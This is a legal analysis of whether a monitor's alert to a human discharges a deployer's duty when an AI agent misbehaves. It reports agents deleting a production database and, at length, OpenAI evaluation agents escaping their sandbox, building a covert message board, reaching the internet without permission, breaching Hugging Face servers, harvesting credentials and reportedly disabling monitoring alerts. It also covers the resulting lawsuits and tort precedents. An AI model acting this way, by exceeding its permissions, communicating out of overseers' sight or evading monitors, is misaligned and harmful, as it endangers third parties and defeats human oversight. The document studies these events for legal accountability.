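# Does Alerting a Human Discharge a Deployer's Legal Duty When an AI System Behaves Anomalously?

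## What it means to say that an alert discharges a duty

An organisation that uses an autonomous AI system, its deployer, can set up a monitor that sends an alert when the system does something the deployer never intended or authorised. An alert is a message telling a person that something may be wrong. Stopping, pausing or limiting the system takes a separate intervention by a person or other software. If harm follows, the deployer may argue that it discharged its duty, meaning that it did enough, by alerting somebody. The injured party may reply that the deployer should have stopped the system. This dispute falls mainly under negligence, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

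In a hypothetical case, a company that stores patient records for medical clinics uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to remove duplicates from its databases. At two o'clock the agent starts deleting records that are not duplicates. A minute later the monitor messages the engineer on call, who glances at the message and takes it for a false alarm. Nobody acts until four. By then several clinics have lost files, and at one of them a patient whose allergy note was deleted receives the wrong drug and ends up in hospital.

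The law firm Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small software firm. An AI coding agent ran into a login problem, found an access key in a configuration file, and deleted the entire production database and all the backups in nine seconds.

### What the patient would have to prove

The Arizona Supreme Court listed the elements of a negligence claim in *Ernest Quiroz Et Ux v. Alcoa Inc* (2018): a duty to meet a certain standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damages. The hospital stay counts as damages. Breach depends on what a reasonable company would have done. *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Stapleton, 2009) quotes the main factors from section 3 of that Restatement: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity,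 and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced the risk. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of American case law, and it binds no court until that court adopts it.

Causation depends on comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. Stapleton imagines a driver who hits a child at forty miles an hour, where thirty was the highest reasonable speed. The proper comparison is with the same drive at thirty, not with the driver staying at home. For the clinic's patient, the comparison is with a world in which the company still ran the agent but took the precaution it wrongly left out. If that precaution was a prompt human response, two hours left plenty of time for it, but the patient would also have to show that the allergy note still existed when a reasonable engineer would have paused the agent. At PocketOS, nobody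 could have read an alert in nine seconds, let alone acted on it, so a claimant would have to point to something earlier, such as the agent's access to the key or the lack of an automatic stop.

A regulator enforcing a written rule usually doesn't need an injured plaintiff, because breaking the rule is enough. The Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that regulators can fine companies under the EU's AI Act for failing to disclose certain AI interactions. If a rule required the records company to pause a malfunctioning system within ten minutes, the company broke it at 2.10, even if every file was later restored from a backup. The company complied at 2.01 if the rule required only a prompt message to a responsible person, even though the patient still ended up in hospital.

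### Three meanings of "discharge"

People who say that an alert discharges a duty may mean any of three things, and the records company could succeed on one and fail on the others.

They may mean that there was no breach, because reasonable care required only that the system send the alert. The company would argue that its engineer was competent, that wrongful deletions are rare, and that an agent that halted at every odd pattern would be of little use to the clinics. Whether a warning can replace other precautions is an old dispute in tort law, and courts have decided it differently for different dangers.

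The company may instead accept that it was careless but blame the harm on the person who ignored the alert. That is an argument about causation and shares of blame. A later act by someone else can sometimes relieve an earlier wrongdoer of all liability (lawyers call this a superseding cause). Otherwise, a jury may divide the responsibility. Under a new California statute, Assembly Bill 316, companies that developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by blaming the technology itself, but they can still argue that others share responsibility, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. The person who received the alert is an obvious candidate.

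Finally, a statute, regulation or contract may make notice sufficient. A company that gives notice in time has then complied with that rule, even if a jury might find it careless. But it has complied only with that rule, so the patient can still sue in negligence unless the rule also bars private claims.

### Who receives the alert

In the invented case, the alert went to the deployer's employee. It could instead have gone to a customer or operator, such as a clinic administrator who could pause the system; to an independent professional or authority, such as the treating doctor or a data-protection regulator; or to the patient, who is the person at risk.

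Each of these outsiders makes choices independently of the company. If the clinic administrator reads the message and does nothing, despite being able to pause the agent with one click, the company can at least argue that the clinic should bear some of the loss. A doctor who learns that files are missing can ask about allergies before prescribing. A patient can also speak up if the message arrives before they receive the drug and is clear to a layperson.

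An alert to the company's own engineer gives the company much less legal protection, because the law treats the message as still inside the company. This follows from two rules of agency law, the law on how one person's acts and knowledge affect another's legal position.

### Imputed knowledge and employer liability

In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An employee is an agent in this sense, but an AI agent is not, because a machine or computer program cannot be one even when it serves as an intermediary (Kleinberger, 2011). The rule on agents' knowledge therefore applies to what the engineer learned, not to what the monitor recorded at 2.01.

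That rule is section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which imputes to the principal a fact that the agent "knows or has reason to know" if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which a federal appeals court held homeowners to an arbitration clause that a manufacturer had printed on its packages of roof shingles. The court reasoned in part that the homeowners could not plead ignorance of the terms because their roofers had opened the packages.

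The company is not helped by the fact that the engineer told nobody. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) explains that imputation applies whether or not the agent passes the fact on. DeMott, the Reporter (in effect the lead drafter) for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, justifies this partly by incentives, because employees often sense that their principal would rather not hear bad news.

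DeMott illustrates "reason to know" with an estate agent who sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundation, understands that sawdust suggests termites, and checks no further for fear of delaying the sale. The law treats the seller as knowing what the agent had reason to know. An engineer who reads "mass deletion in progress" and closes the window is in much the same position. DeMott distinguishes facts that someone merely "should know" because doing the job properly would have revealed them. For an engineer who never opened the alert queue, the contents of the alert fall into this second category. The law does not impute such facts to the company, but that helps the company little. If it owed the patient a duty and left the performance to the engineer, the engineer's failure puts the company in breach.

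The companion rule appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under section 2.04, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, which section 7.07 defines to include work the employer assigned. An on-call engineer who ignores an alert is still doing assigned work, though badly. If the engineer was negligent, the company is liable and cannot escape liability by blaming the engineer. English law seems similar. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that sets out how English law applies to new technology. In the taskforce's view, an organisation is not vicariously liable for an AI tool, but it can be for a person's negligent misuse of one.

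An employee's knowledge counts as the company's only if it is material to the employee's job, so an alert sent to someone in marketing may not count. DeMott adds that the law does not impute to the company facts an employee must keep confidential for another party, or facts the employee has forgotten, though some courts presume that people remember what they learned recently, such as from an alert two hours earlier. The law also does not impute knowledge in a narrow range of cases where the employee acted entirely against the employer, as when a third party bribes the employee to stay silent. This exception does not cover mixed motives, so it would probably not apply to an engineer who kept quiet for fear of blame.

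Section 2.04 does not cover an employee on an independent course of conduct meant to serve no purpose of the employer. It also requires a tort by the employee. An engineer who receives fifty alerts an hour and has no authority to pause anything may have acted reasonably. The patient would then have to base the claim on the company's own decision to arrange the work that way.

The records company can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletions before 2.01, a defence that Independent Tribune expects AI companies to raise, and it can point to the monitor as evidence of care. But the 2.01 alert is also evidence that the company knew of the problem for the following 119 minutes. A competitor with no monitor would face a weaker case on knowledge, though it might have to explain why it had no monitor.

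Ramakrishnan worries in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the prospect of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. A deployer deciding how closely to watch its agent faces much the same incentive. But imputation can also help a careful company because, as DeMott notes, what an employee knew may help to show that the employee acted reasonably. If the engineer had read the alert and paused the agent at 2.05, the alert log would be the company's strongest evidence of reasonable care.

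### Why a deployer is not a bystander

The company might argue, more radically, that it did nothing to the patient and that failing to step in is no wrong. At common law, a passer-by who leaves a stranger's baby to drown in a puddle breaches no duty of care, and Stapleton reports a "virtually universal consensus" on this among common-law countries. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, people whose conduct has created a risk of physical harm to others ordinarily owe them reasonable care (section 7), but ordinarily owe no duty if it has not (section 37).

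Whether the company had a duty depends largely on what counts as its conduct. If only the two hours count, the company merely failed to pause the agent. But under a comment to section 37, courts are to consider the actor's "entire conduct", which Stapleton illustrates with a driver who fails to brake. Failing to brake is an omission, but it happens in the course of driving, so the driver is not a bystander. Running an AI agent that can delete medical records seems similar to driving, and failing to pause it seems similar to failing to brake. Whether the company knew of the danger beforehand does not affect duty. On Stapleton's reading, a person can create a risk unknowingly, and foreseeability matters at the breach stage, where the alert becomes important.

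Under section 39, the company's duty would not end just because it had configured the agent with all due care. Someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if that conduct was blameless. Stapleton, working from a 2005 draft, calls this section incoherent and gives the example of a shopkeeper who carefully locks a gun in a box on a high shelf and then does nothing about it for years. Courts would no doubt hold the shopkeeper to a continuing duty, but Stapleton would base it on the shopkeeper's control over the gun. This criticism does not help deployers, because Stapleton's preferred rule, a duty to manage a thing under one's control and to act if one loses that control, fits a malfunctioning AI agent rather well.

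These sections concern physical harm, however, so they apply to the patient but less clearly to the clinics, which lost files and money. The clinics' claims may depend on their contracts with the company. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when an AI model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, which suggests that the duty does not already extend that far.

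American states also disagree about the Restatement's approach. Smith (2023) writes that Iowa adopted the Restatement's definition of duty in 2009, having previously weighed the parties' relationship, foreseeability and public policy. Arizona's court rejected the framework in *Quiroz* and held that an employer owed the public no duty over asbestos fibres that workers carried home on their clothes. The Restatement removes foreseeability from the duty question, as Steenson (2023) explains. In a state that still considers foreseeability when deciding duty, an alert could affect whether the company owed a duty at all.

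### An undecided question

No court appears to have decided whether alerting a human discharges a deployer's duty when an autonomous AI agent misbehaves. According to Ramakrishnan, American courts have only started to adjudicate the first large batch of tort suits about foundation models, the general-purpose models inside today's agents. Few cases on AI harm have reached the English courts, according to *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), from the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court.

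Negligence is the most likely ground for such a case. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and norms of reasonable practice are still emerging. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing tort law can handle AI agents with some targeted refinements. That may well be right, but it leaves open how fast somebody must respond to an alert and whether software should respond first. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, suggests that courts may examine how a company monitored an agent's outputs and responded to incidents. The records company would do well on monitoring but badly on response.

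One pending suit comes close to this question. In September 2026, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court over a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. The legal news service Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the central allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok and failed to rein them in. The allegation is unproven, but the nonprofit is using OpenAI's knowledge as part of its case.

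## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The lawsuit that Law360 describes arose from OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking the test escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agents. It had a warning on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, when its on-call staff investigated an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym run, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

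Almost everything public about that decision comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation on the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people who spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, and it covers the agents' behaviour, not the June decision. OpenAI's report mentions that decision in one sentence and gives no reasons for it.

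### What staff saw before the intrusion

The trouble began in May, during training. OpenAI intended most agents to work alone and many to work without the internet. Some agents started leaving notes for one another in a shared internal tool that supplied them with software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not allowed. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention any response to these observations.

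On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the shared tool. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning inside the research network. Responders linked the scanning to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the shared tool as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The advice to let the run continue came after these findings.

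Unlike the engineer in the clinic example, who glanced at a message and took it for a false alarm, the staff who received this alert read it, investigated and got the diagnosis largely right. Responding to the alert was their job, but they decided against the intervention. Perhaps this was because a test of hacking skill ought to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, and they thought the environment would hold. The agents had created administrator accounts the evening before the June alert, but responders did not find them until July, so the staff may also have underestimated how far things had gone.

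The agents kept control of the tool for another week, and late on 4 July their heavy use knocked it out of service. OpenAI gives two slightly different accounts of what happened next. According to the body of its report, a monitoring alert prompted the investigation on 5 July, but according to the chronology at the end, responders noticed the odd activity while restoring the service. Either way, responders then found the administrator-level compromise, took the tool offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. They rebuilt the tool with tighter restrictions, and OpenAI told its vendor about the weakness on 6 July. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

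According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of agents communicating. This suggests poor internal communication, since the June responders had identified the message board eight days earlier.

In a negligence case, the gap between what the responders knew and what their leaders knew would probably not help OpenAI. The imputation rule applies whether or not the responders passed on what they found, and what an on-call responder learns about an alert is clearly material to the responder's duties. It is less certain that the May observation would be imputed to OpenAI, because OpenAI does not say which team made it or whether handling such matters was part of that team's work.

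However, the law could impute only what somebody actually knew or had reason to know. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were misusing an internal tool, and some of them knew that agents had been on the internet. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone expected an attack on another company. There were hints of one on 13 and 26 May, when agents in other training runs used Hugging Face credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed online to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI reports that its records include this activity, but does not say that anyone noticed it at the time.

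### Whether stopping earlier would have helped

If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June, that alone might have changed little. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and the intrusion came from runs that started after that pause. A claimant relying on the June alert would therefore have to argue for a longer suspension, such as one lasting until someone had connected the May observation with the June findings.

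Action in May might have mattered more. The research model behind most of the intrusion was in training while it had access to the first message board and the forbidden internet connection. OpenAI believes that this training reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels, which probably made the agents more likely to come up with a message board later. If the team that saw the problem in May had got the training environment closed off, the habit might have been weaker. That is uncertain, and a claimant would have to prove it was more likely than not.

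### The intrusion

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do. Two models took part: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and the internal research model, which did most of the damage. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began looking for the answers elsewhere and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them.

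By 8 July the agents had internet access and a new message board. On 10 July one of them found a set of exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI adds that none of this improved their scores, because many of the agents already had the answer the grader required and wrongly inferred that the grader would check for more.

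The nonprofit suing OpenAI puts the number of agents that took part in the breach at about 700, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the independent investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. The figures may well be compatible, since an agent could use the message board without taking part in the breach.

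Unlike the PocketOS incident, the attack was slow enough for people to have stopped it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. But OpenAI reports no alert to its staff between 5 and 19 July, so they had nothing to respond to during the intrusion.

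### From disclosure to attribution

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led OpenAI to intervene came at 12.03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring picked up unusual use of credentials connected with the shared tool. Responders started stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17.37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, according to the chronology in the technical report, agents read 956 entries in the system where OpenAI keeps its passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. They also gained administrator control of a research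 cluster. Staff took this alert seriously, but agents did a good deal of harm before the intervention began.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after an intrusion into its systems. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and announced its involvement on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

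### Competing accounts of who noticed

In its first post about the incident, OpenAI (2026) described how its models had reached Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". It credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own systems. Most readers would have concluded that each company had detected the same attack on its own systems.

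The August technical report supports a weaker claim, because the 19 July alert came six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended and concerned the agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI writes that this activity was "not part of" the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face compromise, and that it saw no connection on 19 July. It found the link a day later, partly from what Hugging Face told it.

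California's Attorney General, who sued OpenAI in November, is more critical. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's claim that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. That claim is fair if it means that OpenAI first heard of an attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face's announcement. If it means that Hugging Face identified OpenAI as the source, it conflicts with the technical report, which says that OpenAI's responders found the credentials and contacted Hugging Face.

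The technical report deserves the most weight of the three. It gives times to the minute and includes admissions that the first post left out, such as the 27 June decision. But it is still OpenAI's account of its own conduct, prepared with help from experts it had retained to assist its lawyers. In every version, no monitor alerted OpenAI to the intrusion into Hugging Face while it was happening. Any argument that OpenAI had notice in time to prevent the intrusion has to rest on the events of May, 27 June and 5 July.

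### Hindsight and the promised changes

OpenAI accepts that, looking back, some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI thus concedes that an earlier response was possible, but not that anyone should have made one. Negligence depends on what was foreseeable at the time, so a signal that became clear only afterwards does not prove carelessness. But the June responders found out on the day that the agents had improvised a message board and were moving around the network, although they did not yet know where this would lead.

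OpenAI's remedies begin with faster alerts. It is extending a system that monitors the models' written reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify security and research teams within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

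Of these changes, this last rule matters most to the question of alerts. It would require staff to pause the run unless they could show that nothing was wrong, whereas in June they could investigate, confirm that something was wrong, and leave the run going. The responders of 27 June could hardly have shown that nothing was wrong, since they had confirmed the activity was real. It is less clear that the rule would have applied to them, because OpenAI sets it out for pages from the new monitors, and the June alert came from an ordinary security tool. The alert also concerned scanning, which OpenAI might not have put in the most severe category.

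When OpenAI published the report, none of these measures could stop a run automatically. The company was "working on infrastructure" to end evaluations if the people it pages do not respond within a short time, and it was building tools that would let responders halt many runs at once. The tools would still need a person to use them. The infrastructure would end a run automatically, but only if nobody responded, so it would not have triggered on 27 June, when staff did respond.

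OpenAI's coding product has something closer to an automatic stop. A second model can review an agent's riskier actions and either block them or ask the user to confirm. This reviewer was not switched on in the evaluation, but in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the intrusion runs that OpenAI tested.

OpenAI also says that its expanded monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would be useful if the person paged stopped the run, and the claim assumes that the monitoring stays on. According to California's Attorney General, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging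 Face hack*). A deployer can hardly rely on having alerted a human if the system can block the alert.

### Demands from the states

State attorneys general acted first, with a multistate letter on 4 August in which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and others complained that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was secure and isolated. Fifteen states joined the coalition, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the tests behind the hack until it could show that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way.

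Alabama went further on 21 August, opening an investigation under its consumer protection laws and issuing a subpoena for documents (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked a court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Florida made the request in a lawsuit it had filed in June, before the intrusion.

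The coalition wrote its letter three weeks before OpenAI published the technical report. The complaint quoted above is about containment and would apply equally if no monitor had ever sent an alert. The plaintiffs in the two lawsuits over the intrusion sued after the report came out and could use its statements about what OpenAI knew.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Its main claim relies on California's computer crime statute, section 502 of the Penal Code, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes somebody else to access it. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI did this to Hugging Face, took or used the company's data without permission, and introduced a "computer contaminant"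 into its systems.

LASST is not the victim of that alleged crime, so it sues through a second statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. It has to show an injury of its own, and it says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the incident. It also argues, as a separate claim of unfairness, that OpenAI pushes the cost of its unsafe decisions on to everybody else, and it points to a public letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to put cyber defence first (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

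LASST is suing for injunctions and its legal fees, but not damages. One of the injunctions would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

For alerts, the crucial word in section 502 is "knowingly". Lotz reports that one of the two ways LASST tries to satisfy it is by alleging that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face. There is evidence for something like this, since the independent investigators found agents whose written reasoning described their conduct as out of scope and unethical. It is harder to treat this as OpenAI's knowledge, because the imputation rule does not extend to computer programs. California's new bar on blaming an AI system's autonomy, in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, removes a defence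 but does not obviously establish a state of mind that the plaintiff has to prove.

LASST also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", and the alerts could matter to this allegation. LASST can point out that staff saw forbidden internet access in May, diagnosed the misuse of the shared tool on 27 June, found a full compromise on 5 July, and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI can answer that none of this concerned Hugging Face. It can add that wilful blindness normally means deliberately avoiding a fact one suspects, whereas its staff investigated each alert and, in July, tried to fix what they found.

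OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument in that exchange on the facts now public, although internal messages could change that. The suit also relies on decisions made before any alert, such as switching off safeguards and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

If the court ruled for LASST on wilful blindness, a deployer whose staff review an alert and leave the system running could, in some circumstances, be treated as knowing what the system does next. Other deployers could learn much less from a ruling for OpenAI, because section 502, as LASST invokes it, concerns knowledge, and a company can be careless in failing to prevent an intrusion it did not know about. The court might also dismiss the case without considering the alerts, on the ground that diverted staff hours are not the right kind of injury.

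### California's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in the same court on 16 November, bringing two claims for the state. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

The first is public nuisance, broadly a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The state lists other incidents to show that the Hugging Face intrusion was foreseeable and part of a pattern. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that agents entered their systems.

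The second claim alleges deception under the Unfair Competition Law, which LASST also uses. The state alleges that OpenAI misled users and the public about its testing, and Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. On the two claims, California seeks an injunction, an order to end the harm, the surrender of profits from the practices, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The state also complains that OpenAI answered a September subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

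OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. None of OpenAI's reported replies to either suit relies on the argument that alerting its own staff was enough.

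In the nuisance claim, the alerts could serve as evidence that OpenAI knew of a hazard and carried on. The judge would assess the testing programme as a whole, without having to decide whether the on-call staff acted reasonably on 27 June. In deciding on an injunction, the judge would also consider whether the danger continues. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause unless they can rule out a real problem would then count in its favour, but the October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring would count against it.

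An injunction could also go further than any damages award by specifying what OpenAI must do when a monitor raises an alert, including stopping the run. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, though other deployers and their lawyers would read it. A settlement might contain similar terms but would not decide any question of law.

An alert that staff reviewed but did not act on matters to the deception claim only in light of what OpenAI had told people. If the company had promised the public that it stopped tests whenever agents broke out of bounds, the June decision would be strong evidence that the promise was false. Without such a promise, the decision could be quite careless without deceiving anyone.

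As of early December 2026, neither suit appears to have produced a ruling, and neither reportedly includes a negligence claim. Negligence is the one claim that would require a court to compare what the staff did on 27 June with what a reasonable organisation would have done. The natural plaintiff for that claim is Hugging Face. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons". OpenAI's first post about the incident included thanks from Hugging Face's chief executive for OpenAI's collaboration, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme. If Hugging Face did sue, the nature of its losses would also be an obstacle. As far as anyone has reported, it lost data, credentials and staff time, which the ordinary duty of care covers less clearly than physical harm to a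 patient.

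## Three tort cases on warning someone and doing no more

Without a negligence ruling on AI agents, lawyers will have to argue from older cases about warnings, and three American decisions are especially useful. In Texas, a tyre maker warned the person at risk although it could have made the tyre safer. In Illinois, hospital staff let a patient's leg deteriorate under the care of a doctor who was not fixing the problem. In New York, a company that customers paid to pass on fire alarms ignored one.

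### A warning label and a safer tyre

The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) concerned a mechanic, Roberto Martinez, who tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel rim. A prominent label on the tyre showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air, and warned users never to mount the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim and never to lean over it while inflating it. Martinez did both. He thought the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. The tyre exploded, and the wheel struck his head.

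Martinez argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the steel-wire edge that holds a tyre to its rim. He did not complain about the label. Goodrich's bead had several thin strands and a splice, and was prone to break when someone forced the tyre on to the wrong rim. Competitors had adopted a thicker single strand by the early 1980s. Goodrich's own expert testified that on the wrong rim the existing bead might break at 60 pounds per square inch, and the single strand not until at least 130. Goodrich began using the single strand in another type of truck tyre in 1991, a year after making the tyre that injured Martinez.

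Goodrich relied on comment j to section 402A of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under that comment, a seller may assume that people will read and heed a warning, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective. The court refused to follow the comment and voted five to four to uphold the jury's finding of a defect.

The majority preferred section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out makes the product "not reasonably safe". Under comment l, the maker must adopt a safer design where one is reasonably possible, rather than rely on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum" of risk, because a warning may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or lack the motivation to obey it. If no safer design is reasonable,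 an adequate warning will normally be enough. The trade magazine In Compliance therefore tells manufacturers that once they have made the product as safe as they reasonably can, they can rely on an adequate warning, even knowing that some users will ignore it.

The court held that the warning label was one factor for the jury to weigh and did not automatically entitle Goodrich to win.

Justice Hecht, who wrote the dissent, also rejected comment j, so all nine judges agreed that a warning does not always protect the maker. Hecht would have ruled for Goodrich because this warning worked. Only one other person had ever claimed an injury from mounting a tyre with such a label on the wrong rim. The stronger bead would have made an explosion less likely but still possible, since a mechanic could keep adding air. Hecht also distinguished a worker who slips, whom a warning sign cannot help, from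 someone who knowingly takes a risk. Martinez had changed about a thousand tyres and admitted knowing better than to lean over one.

The majority answered that the label's record was relevant and might persuade many juries. But this jury had also heard how an accident could happen despite the label and how the redesigned tyre would have prevented it.

### The automatic stop as a safer design

For a deployer, the equivalent of the stronger bead is software that halts or limits the agent without waiting for a person. If a court applied the Texas reasoning, the records company in the clinic example could not defeat the claim just by proving that its monitor had alerted an engineer. The jury could still ask why the monitor could not pause a mass deletion.

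The company might still win before the jury. The Texas Supreme Court required a claimant to show that the safety benefits of the alternative foreseeably outweigh its costs, including any new dangers. An agent that halts halfway through merging two patient files might leave both unusable, and one that halts several times a day might drive the clinics back to error-prone manual work. The company would find it harder to argue against a pause limited to bulk deletions, because such a pause has few drawbacks and deletions can usually wait.

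Deployers could also use Hecht's argument about numbers. Goodrich pointed out that 33 of the 34 earlier lawsuits over mismatched tyres involved tyres without the picture warning. That suggests the label was quite effective, although the figures do not show how many tyres of each kind were in use. A deployer would have similar evidence if its records showed that its engineers had dealt with nearly every serious alert in time. Without such records, it would have to ask the jury to assume that its alerts were effective.

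The records company's position is weaker than Goodrich's in one respect. Goodrich's label reached Martinez, who could have protected himself by standing to one side of the wheel, whereas the company's alert reached an engineer and the patient knew nothing about it. Hecht's point about people who knowingly take a risk has little force when someone else is injured.

In other respects the comparison favours the deployer. Martinez sued under strict product liability, which applies to businesses that sell products, and the court did not rule on his negligence claim. The records company provides a service, and a court may well decide that running an agent is not selling a product.

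The difference also affects the evidence. The jury heard about Goodrich's later redesign because Texas's rule against using later safety measures as proof of fault did not apply to strict liability. In a negligence claim, that rule would have kept the redesign out unless it served some other purpose, such as proving that the safer bead was feasible when Goodrich disputed it. Under such a rule, a claimant could not use OpenAI's new practice of pausing unless staff can rule out a real problem as proof that leaving the run going in June was careless. The rule would not exclude evidence of the practice if the incident happened after OpenAI adopted it.

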